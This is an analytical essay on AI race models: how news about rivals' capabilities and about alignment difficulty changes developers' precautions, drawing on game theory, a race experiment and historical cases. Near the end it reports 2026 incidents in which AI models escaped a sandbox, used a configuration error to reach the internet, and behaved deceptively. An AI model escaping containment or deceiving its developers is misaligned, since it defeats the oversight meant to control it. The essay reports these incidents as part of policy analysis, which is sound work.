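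The condition shows that news about a rival's precautions matters as well as news about its capability. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a player's system has a 40% chance of being safe, while its rival's has a 90% chance. The right-hand side is then negative, so the player should put more into safety, because it would be better off losing to this rival than winning.

The essay offers a different explanation for why ignorance is safe in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell at what point its chance of winning would jump, so a small cut in precautions raises that chance only slightly. Luck has much the same effect. If luck already smooths out the jump, public knowledge of capabilities can do less harm, which agrees with the findings of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

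One reader argues in a comment on the essay that such jumps mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody is sure who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture much of the value. The first reason amounts to low decisiveness. The second lowers enmity but doesn't remove the jump, so it supports publicity only as far as low enmity does.

Both reasons would be weaker if AI systems began to speed up AI research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the possibility that each level of capability rapidly leads to the next, which could turn a modest lead into a large one. It also points out that the threat of cyberattacks by rivals could keep any developer from gaining a large lead.

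### What enmity depends on

Enmity measures how bad it is to lose compared with a disaster, so it depends on how bad the competitors think a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about two states racing towards superintelligence, allows a disaster to be far worse than defeat. Suppose a state values victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0 and a disaster at −4. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, where a disaster is 0 and victory is 1, defeat is worth 0.8, so enmity is only 0.2. Two bitter rivals can therefore have low enmity if both fear a disaster enough. According to the table, public knowledge is then the safer of the two, with a risk of 19% against 44%.

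Sharing the prize has a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* considers an agreement under which the winner donates part of its profits to good causes. If the winner donated half its profits, and competitors regarded the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 would fall to 0.5. With two teams, a *µ* of 1 and public capabilities, the risk would then fall from 59% to 42%.

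Roussel and colleagues agree that racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level, and that technological uncertainty makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions. But they also describe cases in which the laggard races despite a wide gap. A leader that fears disaster pauses, and the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. This can happen because each state in their model can only pause or race, so a pausing leader cannot adjust its precautions to stay just ahead. News of a wide gap is therefore less reassuring if the leader responds by stopping completely.

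### Fixed capabilities and a single choice

In both race models, a team's capability is fixed before the race starts, and the team chooses only how careful to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to enlarge their budgets much. It is less suitable for companies that can raise money and buy more computing power when they learn that they are behind. Learning this could change how much these companies spend, as well as how they divide their spending between safety and speed.

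*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) reports a 2013 result by Wasser, for contests in which competitors choose their effort, that resembles the ranking in the race models. When average costs are equal, competitors with no information put in less total effort than those with private or complete information, but neither private nor complete information always produces more effort than the other. If greater effort means greater haste, this suggests that ignorance is safer even when capabilities are not fixed, and that disclosure between informed rivals helps in some cases but not in others.

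The teams in the race models also choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, contrast such static games with their own, in which firms can change speed at any time in response to what they see. A comment on the 2018 essay proposes a game with hundreds of rounds, in which investing in capabilities in one round brings more money and power for the next. The temptation to neglect safety would then come from steady short-term rewards, and learning that a rival was close would matter less than it does in a race with a single finish line.

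Other assumptions affect the results too. In the race models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also count, each state gains less from its own care, and risk rises in their examples under all three kinds of knowledge. They also draw each state's capability independently. Real laboratories hire from one another and read the same papers, which probably makes their capabilities more similar than independent draws. Narrow leads would then be more common, and publicity more dangerous, than the formulas imply. But laboratories that already expected to be close would learn little from confirmation.

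In a summary of their work for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. The models are more useful for showing which conditions matter than for estimating the risk in any actual race.

### Can a team be ignorant of its own capability?

The safest case in both models assumes that teams do not know how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that this was close to true of AI research, because organisations knew their own resources and knowledge but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Laboratories now test their own systems constantly, so the assumption fits less well, although they may still not know how much work remains. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower limit on what states know, since a real state is likely to have some idea of how to build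 the technology.

Ignorance would also be hard to preserve, because each team gains by learning its own capability. In the example with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, a team that secretly learned only its own capability would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.52. If both teams did this and each took the other's knowledge into account, each team's expected payoff would fall to 0.33. Neither team can protect itself by staying ignorant alone, because it would still face a rival that knew its own capability and adjusted its precautions accordingly.

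In practice, the choice is usually between private and public knowledge. A regulator who knew how far apart two laboratories were might want to announce the gap only when it was wide, so that the leader would know it had time to be careful. But if the laboratories knew of this policy, they would take silence to mean the gap was narrow.

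## How people, governments and laboratories react to news about rivals

The race models predict that competitors cut precautions when they learn they are nearly level, and that a leader takes more care when it learns its lead is wide. Experiments, military history and the recent record of AI companies provide some evidence on whether people and organisations behave this way. Much of this evidence concerns only speed, and a competitor that hears about a rival can work faster by spending more money, without dropping any safety tests. A company may also have planned a release long before the rival's announcement that seems to have prompted it.

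### A race game played in pairs

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

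Players also earned a few points in each round. If both stepped safely, each earned 1 point, and if both stepped unsafely, each earned 2. If only one stepped unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% that was fixed for each pair.

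For players who make the same choice in every round, the rules give these expected earnings:

| Cap on the risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Under the two higher caps, always playing unsafe earns less than always playing safe against a safe rival, but more against an unsafe one. A little unsafe play is tempting under any cap, because progress alone decides the winner. In a nine-round race with a 60% cap, taking one unsafe step against an always-safe rival raises expected earnings from 59 to 103. The game therefore has the same jump at the finishing line as the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

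Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would take fewer unsafe steps under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. From the second round on, players averaged 56% unsafe steps under both caps, and 64% under the 10% cap, which the researchers added later. The players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, did not predict their behaviour.

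Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies, and it predicts a much sharper reaction than people showed. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the main version of the model predicts 99% unsafe steps under the 10% cap, 98% under the 60% cap and 2% under the 90% cap. The model comes close to what people did only when its players choose with a great deal of randomness.

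### Copying a rival and falling behind

The rival's last move was a better predictor of what players did next. Among players who had just stepped safely, the odds of an unsafe step were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just taken one, which would raise an even chance to 65%. Part of this increase may come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout. In a second analysis that accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

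The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just taken a safe step, a player's odds of choosing an unsafe one were about 1.3 times as high for each step they were behind. This estimate is barely statistically significant at the 0.05 level if the analysis accounts for the player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant if it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just taken an unsafe step, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead were more likely to take another. But players get ahead by taking unsafe steps, so some were leading because they were already inclined to take them.

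Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. They also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of a race and their figures do not isolate the effect of a single move.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence on the value of information is that every player could see the rival's moves, points, risk and progress throughout. It can suggest how people respond to good or bad news about a rival, but not whether they would have been more careful with no news. Testing that would require some pairs to race without seeing each other's progress. Another limitation is that the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

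### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game and compared them with the human players. They also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts, such as the rival's last move and the gap between the players, and measured how much each fact affected the predictions. The table covers people and six of the language models. The seventh, one of Google's Gemini models, took unsafe steps at a rate between those of the other two Gemini models.

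| Player | Unsafe steps in the first five rounds | What best predicted the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% | Cap on the risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% | Nothing in particular |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 73% | Cap on the risk |
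| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (Google) | 83% | Cap on the risk |

GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe steps was within two percentage points of the human average, but it did not react to rivals as people did. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted most like people but took less than half as many unsafe steps. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap, so it responded much more sharply to the stakes than people did.

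People also differed from one another far more than most of the models varied from race to race. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven groups with similar sequences of moves, and human players appeared in all eleven. GPT-5-nano played 95% of its races in three of the groups, all with mostly safe moves.

The models' behaviour depended heavily on how the instructions described the company's executive. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players and no such description, GPT-5-nano took an unsafe step 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With the most risk-loving descriptions, it did so more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because unsafe steps had put the boldest players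 in the lead.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they told it the immediate consequences of each move, its share of unsafe steps rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed.

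In a real laboratory, many people make such decisions together. They see only part of what their rivals are doing and have to consider customers and regulators. The laboratory also has far more at stake than a £2 prize. Pham and colleagues note that the game leaves out regulation, communication, harm to others and doubt about what anyone's technology can do. The human experiment makes it plausible that people copy a rival's haste, but the size of the effect is weak evidence of how strongly a laboratory would react.

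### Sputnik and the missile gap

Governments have reacted to news about rivals with much more at stake. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that each superpower already knew the other had a satellite programme, but the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority. After the launch he prioritised Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit less than four months after Sputnik.

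Emery-Xu and colleagues offer Sputnik as an example of their model's prediction that public news of a close race makes the race more dangerous. Sputnik is good evidence that such news can speed up development, since Eisenhower reversed an earlier decision. It is much weaker evidence that such news leads developers to skip precautions. An American launch failed in December 1957, but rockets often failed at the time, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not identify any check that the United States skipped.

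The news behind the missile gap was false. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If Khrushchev's boast drove the American build-up, it seriously harmed the Soviet Union.

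Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have avoided this risky strategy if the true numbers had been public. By their own figures, however, it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Programmes already under way and fear that the Soviet Union would catch up may explain some of this, but correcting the false belief did not quickly stop the build-up it had helped to start. As with Sputnik, the evidence shows how fast and how much the United States built, but not whether it relaxed its safety rules.

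A wide gap may do more to discourage the side that is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but have not joined a race they would be sure to lose. The gap is not their only reason to hold back, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also rewards such countries with civilian technology, and those that break it risk retaliation. South Africa, by contrast, avoided setting off a race by hiding its progress. It had built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival had started a programme in response.

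### The Manhattan Project after Germany fell behind

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a test of whether a leader relaxes when it learns that its rival is far behind. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about German progress and assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did. Around the same time, the United States moved from research to production, while Germany decided not to prioritise a bomb.

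By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no serious progress, and had told the Americans. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not consider the question settled until reports that Germany had enough raw material were explained. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

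The Allies found firmer proof in November 1944, when Alsos, a mission that followed the advancing armies in search of German research, examined papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who years later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time he was less certain and kept looking for confirmation. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

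Work did not slow down at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. CERN Courier describes it as racing against the clock in 1944, even though Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Few of the staff asked whether they should continue. One who did, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He had joined to deter Hitler from using such a weapon, and he writes that he had no reason to stay once Germany had clearly given up on building one.

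*Rotblat Account* also records why others stayed. Most often they told Rotblat they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Groves had already remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. So the German threat had helped start the project, but by the time that threat disappeared, people had other reasons to continue it.

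This does not refute the race models, since a leader can take more care without giving up the prize. But there is little sign of extra care. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, and the first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945 although some worry remained. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that uncertainty about German progress was part of the reason the United States put development before safety. That may be true of the earlier years, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

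American officials also demanded much more proof of good news than of bad. Compton's assumption was enough to support an acceleration in 1942, but two years later Groves would not accept a finding that rested mainly on the absence of any sign of a German bomb. He had some reason to be cautious. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence describes how the United States, after judging Germany correctly, expected a Soviet bomb no earlier than 1953, almost four years too late. The race models assume that once capabilities become public, competitors know them exactly. If real competitors are quicker to believe that a rival is close than that it is far behind, disclosure will calm races less often than the models imply.

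### News about rivals in the AI industry

AI companies have sometimes reacted to a rival's release within days. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best available model on tests of mathematics and programming. President Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry. A week after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward.

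OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, on 31 January, as it had planned before R1 appeared. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman had announced that o3-mini was finished, that outside safety researchers had tested it and that it would be out in about two weeks. Altman's later statement is direct evidence that R1 made OpenAI want to move faster, but the release of o3-mini adds nothing to that evidence. Neither shows that OpenAI dropped any safety work.

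Google's reaction to ChatGPT comes closer than the DeepSeek episode to showing that a rival's success can weaken precautions. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The following month, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up the reviews meant to keep its AI products fair and ethical, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take in releasing them. This was only a plan, so it does not prove that reviewers later missed anything.

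Altman declared a code red of his own in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. According to press reports of his memo, he told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other work, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped but had not determined the release date, since the model had been in development for months. Moving staff from advertising to ChatGPT can speed up development without weakening safety tests. Showing that a rival's news had weakened the tests would require the testing plan from before the news and a record of the tests the company then ran.

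## Learning that alignment is easier or harder than expected

News about how hard alignment is differs from news about a rival because it concerns a technology that every competitor is building. A laboratory might find that a training method reliably stops models from deceiving their users, or that every known method fails once models become capable enough. Either finding changes the odds of disaster for all the competitors. Good news can still make a race more dangerous if fear of disaster had been holding the competitors back.

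### Two laboratories and a shared risk

Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 1, and each can either pace or race. They split the prize if both pace or both race, and a laboratory that races alone takes all of it. If either of them races, there is a disaster with probability *p*, and then everyone gets 0. A laboratory's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory paces | 0.5 | 0 |
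| Laboratory races | 1 − *p* | 0.5 × (1 − *p*) |

If its rival paces, a laboratory gets 0.5 by pacing and 1 − *p* by racing, so mutual pacing is an equilibrium only if *p* is at least 0.5. Mutual racing is always an equilibrium, because a laboratory that paces alone gets nothing and does not remove the danger. We assume for now that the laboratories pace whenever mutual pacing is an equilibrium. Both prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing at any level of risk, but they can sustain it only when the risk is high enough to deter each from racing while the other paces.

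Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, and neither laboratory knows which. They act on the average, 0.55, so they pace, and each gets 0.5 with no risk of disaster. If published research reveals the true value before they choose, they still pace when it is 0.8, but they race when it is 0.3, and each then expects 0.35. The research therefore lowers each laboratory's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.425 and raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 15%.

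Now suppose that *p* is either 0.2 or 0.7. The average is 0.45, so the laboratories race if they learn nothing more. If they learn that *p* is 0.7, they stop.

| Possible values of *p* | Without news | With public news |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.8 | Both pace: 0.5 each, no risk | 0.425 each, 15% risk |
| 0.2 or 0.7 | Both race: 0.275 each, 45% risk | 0.45 each, 10% risk |

The research is equally accurate in both cases. It does harm in the first case because the laboratories were already being careful, so only good news could change what they did. In the second case they were already racing, so only bad news could change their behavior. If both possible values lie on the same side of 0.5, the news has no value because the laboratories act the same either way.

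The value of the news can switch abruptly from negative to positive. Suppose the two possibilities are still 0.3 and 0.8, but their odds vary. The laboratories pace as long as they put the probability of 0.3 at 60% or less. At 60%, the news lowers each laboratory's expected payoff by 0.09. Just above 60%, they would race without the news, and it raises each one's expected payoff by 0.16. Someone deciding whether to publish would need to know the laboratories' beliefs very precisely to tell which side of 60% they were on.

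The answer also depends on the assumption that the laboratories pace whenever they can. If they distrust each other so much that they race whatever they learn, the news has no value. Alternatively, they might race at an average risk of 0.55 but pace together given clear evidence that the risk is 0.8. In that case, the same research that lowered each laboratory's expected payoff by 0.075 under the original assumption would raise it from 0.225 to 0.425.

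### When only one laboratory learns the risk

A laboratory benefits from secretly learning whether the risk is 0.3 or 0.8 while its rival paces. It races alone when the risk is 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.7, and paces when the risk is 0.8, for a payoff of 0.5. Learning the risk therefore raises its overall expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6, a direct effect of +0.10, and lowers its rival's to 0.25. If both laboratories learn the risk, each expects 0.425, so the rival-response effect is −0.175.

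When the risk is either 0.2 or 0.7, secret knowledge of which it is has no value. The rival races in any case, so the laboratory that learns the risk has to race too, even if the risk is 0.7. Making the news public adds 0.175 to each laboratory's payoff, all of it from the rival's response, so a laboratory that found out that alignment was hard would want its rival to know.

### Two meanings of "alignment is easy"

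The two-laboratory game uses a single number for how hard alignment is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh separate the danger of building systems that outrun safety research from the speed of that research. News about the danger and news about the speed have opposite effects on the competitors.

In the model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm, the leader, is at or below the threshold. While the leader is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard stays the same or increases as the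 leader moves further above the threshold. Firms that pace advance together at speed *g*, staying exactly at the threshold.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A*₁ whose rival has capability *A*₂ earns profits at the rate exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂). Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance by the same amount.

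The model is easiest to follow when the hazard jumps to a constant level *λ* as soon as the leader passes the threshold. Compared with pacing together, racing together makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *λ* is below this figure, the extra growth is worth more to each firm than the safety, and pacing cannot last. Now consider a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival who always races. By slowing to speed *g*, it can stay on the threshold and avoid the hazard until the rival catches up, but it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If *λ* is above that figure, slowing down for a while pays even against such a rival, so constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. With *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the hazard regions are:

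| Region | What the firms can sustain | Hazard if *g* is 0.5 | Hazard if *g* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Racing only | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Middle | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| High | Pacing but not constant racing | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

Suppose the firms believe that the hazard *λ* is 0.8 and that safety research advances at a rate *g* of 0.5, which puts them in the middle region. If they learn that systems above the threshold are only half as dangerous as they thought, the hazard falls to 0.4 and they can sustain only racing. If they learn instead that *g* is 0.9, the same hazard of 0.8 puts them far into the high region. Either discovery could be described as showing that alignment is easier than expected, but the two move the firms in opposite directions.

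Faster safety research favours pacing because it reduces what a firm gives up by not racing. A firm that paces at 0.9 of full speed, for example, gives up little. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in their model, faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain and a lower hazard never makes it easier. But if the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it, constant racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves at almost full speed, because racing firms rise above the threshold only slowly.

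By contrast, a single breakthrough that raises the safety threshold once, without changing how fast it rises afterwards, does no harm. Firms that had been pacing can race up to the new threshold without any risk and then go back to pacing.

A sudden discovery that safety research is further behind than anyone thought can make firms less willing to pause. In this model, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so a longer pause means more risk and more lost profit. With a hazard of 0.8, a *g* of 0.5 and the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, firms that are level will pause only if safety can catch up within about a tenth of a unit of time. In that time, a firm racing against a stationary rival would increase its profits by about 22%. If safety would take longer to catch up, both firms keep racing.

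### Who gains when the hazard is lower

In this model, good news that sets off a race between pacing firms slightly raises their expected payoffs, whereas it lowered them in the two-laboratory game. With the same discount rate and a hazard of 0.8, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm, relative to its current rate of profit, and permanent racing is worth 0.36. If good news lowers the hazard to 0.4, racing is worth 0.42.

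The public fares much worse. Pacing carried no risk, but racing at a hazard of 0.4 brings a 33% chance of disaster within one unit of time and makes one certain in the long run. The firms consider only the profit they would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted any of the losses to society.

In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends as much on what it expects its rival to do as on the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, *g* is again 0.5, and one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival always races, the leader races too, because it gets 0.345 by racing at once and 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. If it expects the rival to pace after catching up, it prefers to pace. The firms can sustain an agreement to pace by threatening to race forever after any breach,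 provided that both do better by pacing than by racing.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies a race in which each firm can only continue or stop for good, and suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. The risk is assumed to be high enough that each firm would stop if the other did. If trust is low, both firms race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Evidence that convinces both firms of the danger may therefore fail to stop them if neither expects the other to act on it.

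*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that the speed of safety research does not depend on what the firms do. A real lab could respond to good news by moving researchers from safety to capabilities, which would slow the safety progress that made pacing attractive. The single threshold implies that safety techniques spread freely between rivals. The results above also hold only if each firm sees the other's progress without delay.

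### How bad a disaster must be to stop a race

Alignment research can change beliefs about how bad a loss of control would be, as well as how likely it is. In a May 2026 model of two states, Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a disaster must appear before a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's own interest. A state that races and wins causes a disaster with 15% probability, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by *C*.

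If two states are equally capable, a safe defeat is worth nothing to either, and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 in their formula), racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Each state's payoff is 0.5 if both pause, and a state that breaks the pause gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). A mutual pause is therefore stable once *C* is at least about 1.6. Mutual racing is also stable until *C* reaches about 8.9, and only above that would a state pause whatever its rival did. This structure matches Fudenberg and Koh's hazard regions, with a wide middle range where both outcomes are possible.

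The two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if technological uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. They fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if uncertainty stays at 0.1 but a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of nothing.

Good news about alignment makes a mutual pause harder to sustain. If the risk of disaster falls from 15% to 5% and racing still gives the same advantage, a pause is stable only when *C* is at least about 6.8. Two states that valued a disaster at −4 could sustain a pause at 15% risk but not at 5%.

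Roussel and colleagues argue that since 2023 governments and the public have come to see a loss of control as a worse outcome. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that any government fears a disaster enough to cross the thresholds in the model. There is also some evidence to the contrary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump in September 2026 as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two of the moratorium model's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause and a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

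Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of the disaster. Two players each decide when to deploy an AI system worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

$$\text{first to deploy}=\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad \text{left behind}=-(1-\pi)D$$

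The expected loss from the disaster appears in both expressions, so it doesn't affect the choice. Each player prefers to go first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether restraint prevents the disaster. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states that both pause avoid it completely. In Tan's model, a player that holds back only leaves its rival to deploy an equally risky system. Tan defends this by treating the race as already under way, so that a player must take its rival's advance as given. That assumption fits badly if the rival would also wait.

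Tan predicts that "warning shots", AI disasters that don't threaten humanity's existence, will not deter racers. But the same formula implies a partial exception. If *I* is 1, evidence that cuts the chance of a safe system from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the value at which players deploy from 1.1 to 2. They wait longer because they are less likely to get the prize, not because they fear the disaster.

Bad news can speed up a player that considers itself safer than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 55% and its rival's at 50%. It deploys once the system is worth 1.8 if *D* is 0, but at 0.9 if *D* is 10, because a worse disaster gives it a stronger reason not to leave deployment to the rival. If both laboratories believe they are the careful one, evidence of danger makes both deploy sooner.

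### When good news justifies going faster

If alignment is easier than people feared, some of the caution was unnecessary, and dropping it may be right. The two-laboratory game doesn't capture this because it assumes pacing has no downside. If pacing together instead delays the prize and reduces its value from 1 to 0.8, each laboratory gets 0.4 when both pace, and pacing is an equilibrium only if *p* is at least 0.6. Racing together is better for both laboratories if *p* is below 0.2.

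If two pacing laboratories learn that *p* is 0.1, they start racing, and each expects 0.45 instead of 0.4. If they learn that *p* is 0.3, they also race, but each then expects only 0.35. For any value between 0.2 and 0.6, the news starts a race that both laboratories would prefer to avoid. If the public would lose more than the laboratories from a disaster, or gain less from the prize, it would also want them to keep pacing at some values of *p* below 0.2.

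Tan's model gives a similar answer by comparing the race with the choice of a planner who cares about both players. The planner counts the disaster twice, once for each player, and deploys only if *V* exceeds (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 10, the two thresholds are:

| Chance that the system is safe | Rivals deploy when *V* exceeds | Planner deploys when *V* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
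| 50% | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.3 |

If the system is worth 5, rivals deploy it at either level of safety. Learning that the chance that it is safe is 90% doesn't change what they do, but the planner would now deploy it too. If the system is worth 1.5, the same news leads rivals to deploy it when the planner still would not. Good news brings the planner's threshold much closer to the rivals', but it also always lowers the rivals' threshold, so whether it helps depends on how much the system is worth.

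### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its AI training more than once in 2026 after bad news about its own systems. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), training resumed on 1 October, after the company tightened security and set teams of AI agents to look for ways to escape.

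OpenAI also scrapped the release of a finished model because it did not meet safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

These episodes are good evidence that bad news can slow a leading developer during a race, but weaker evidence that news about alignment in general would do so. A model that breaks out of its sandbox can harm the company that built it and expose it to lawsuits, which gives that company a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do. The September pause was also short, ending less than a month after the incident. Its main purpose was to improve containment, which can make a misaligned model less dangerous without making it better aligned.

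It is much harder to establish whether rivals slowed down because of OpenAI's bad news. Leaders of competing companies endorsed calls for pacing in September, but a company can endorse pacing without slowing down. A rival that paused after its own incident would be reacting to its own bad news. The clearest evidence would be a company that delayed a training run or a release after learning of OpenAI's problems, even though it had suffered no such incident and faced no new government pressure.

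A pause suggests to rivals that alignment may be harder than they thought, but it also shows them that a competitor has stopped. In the two-laboratory game, a laboratory that believes its rival will pace alone will race to take the whole prize, unless it believes the risk is at least 0.5. Announcing a pause could therefore tempt a rival to race if it did not find the underlying evidence convincing.

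### Whether rivals believe the evidence

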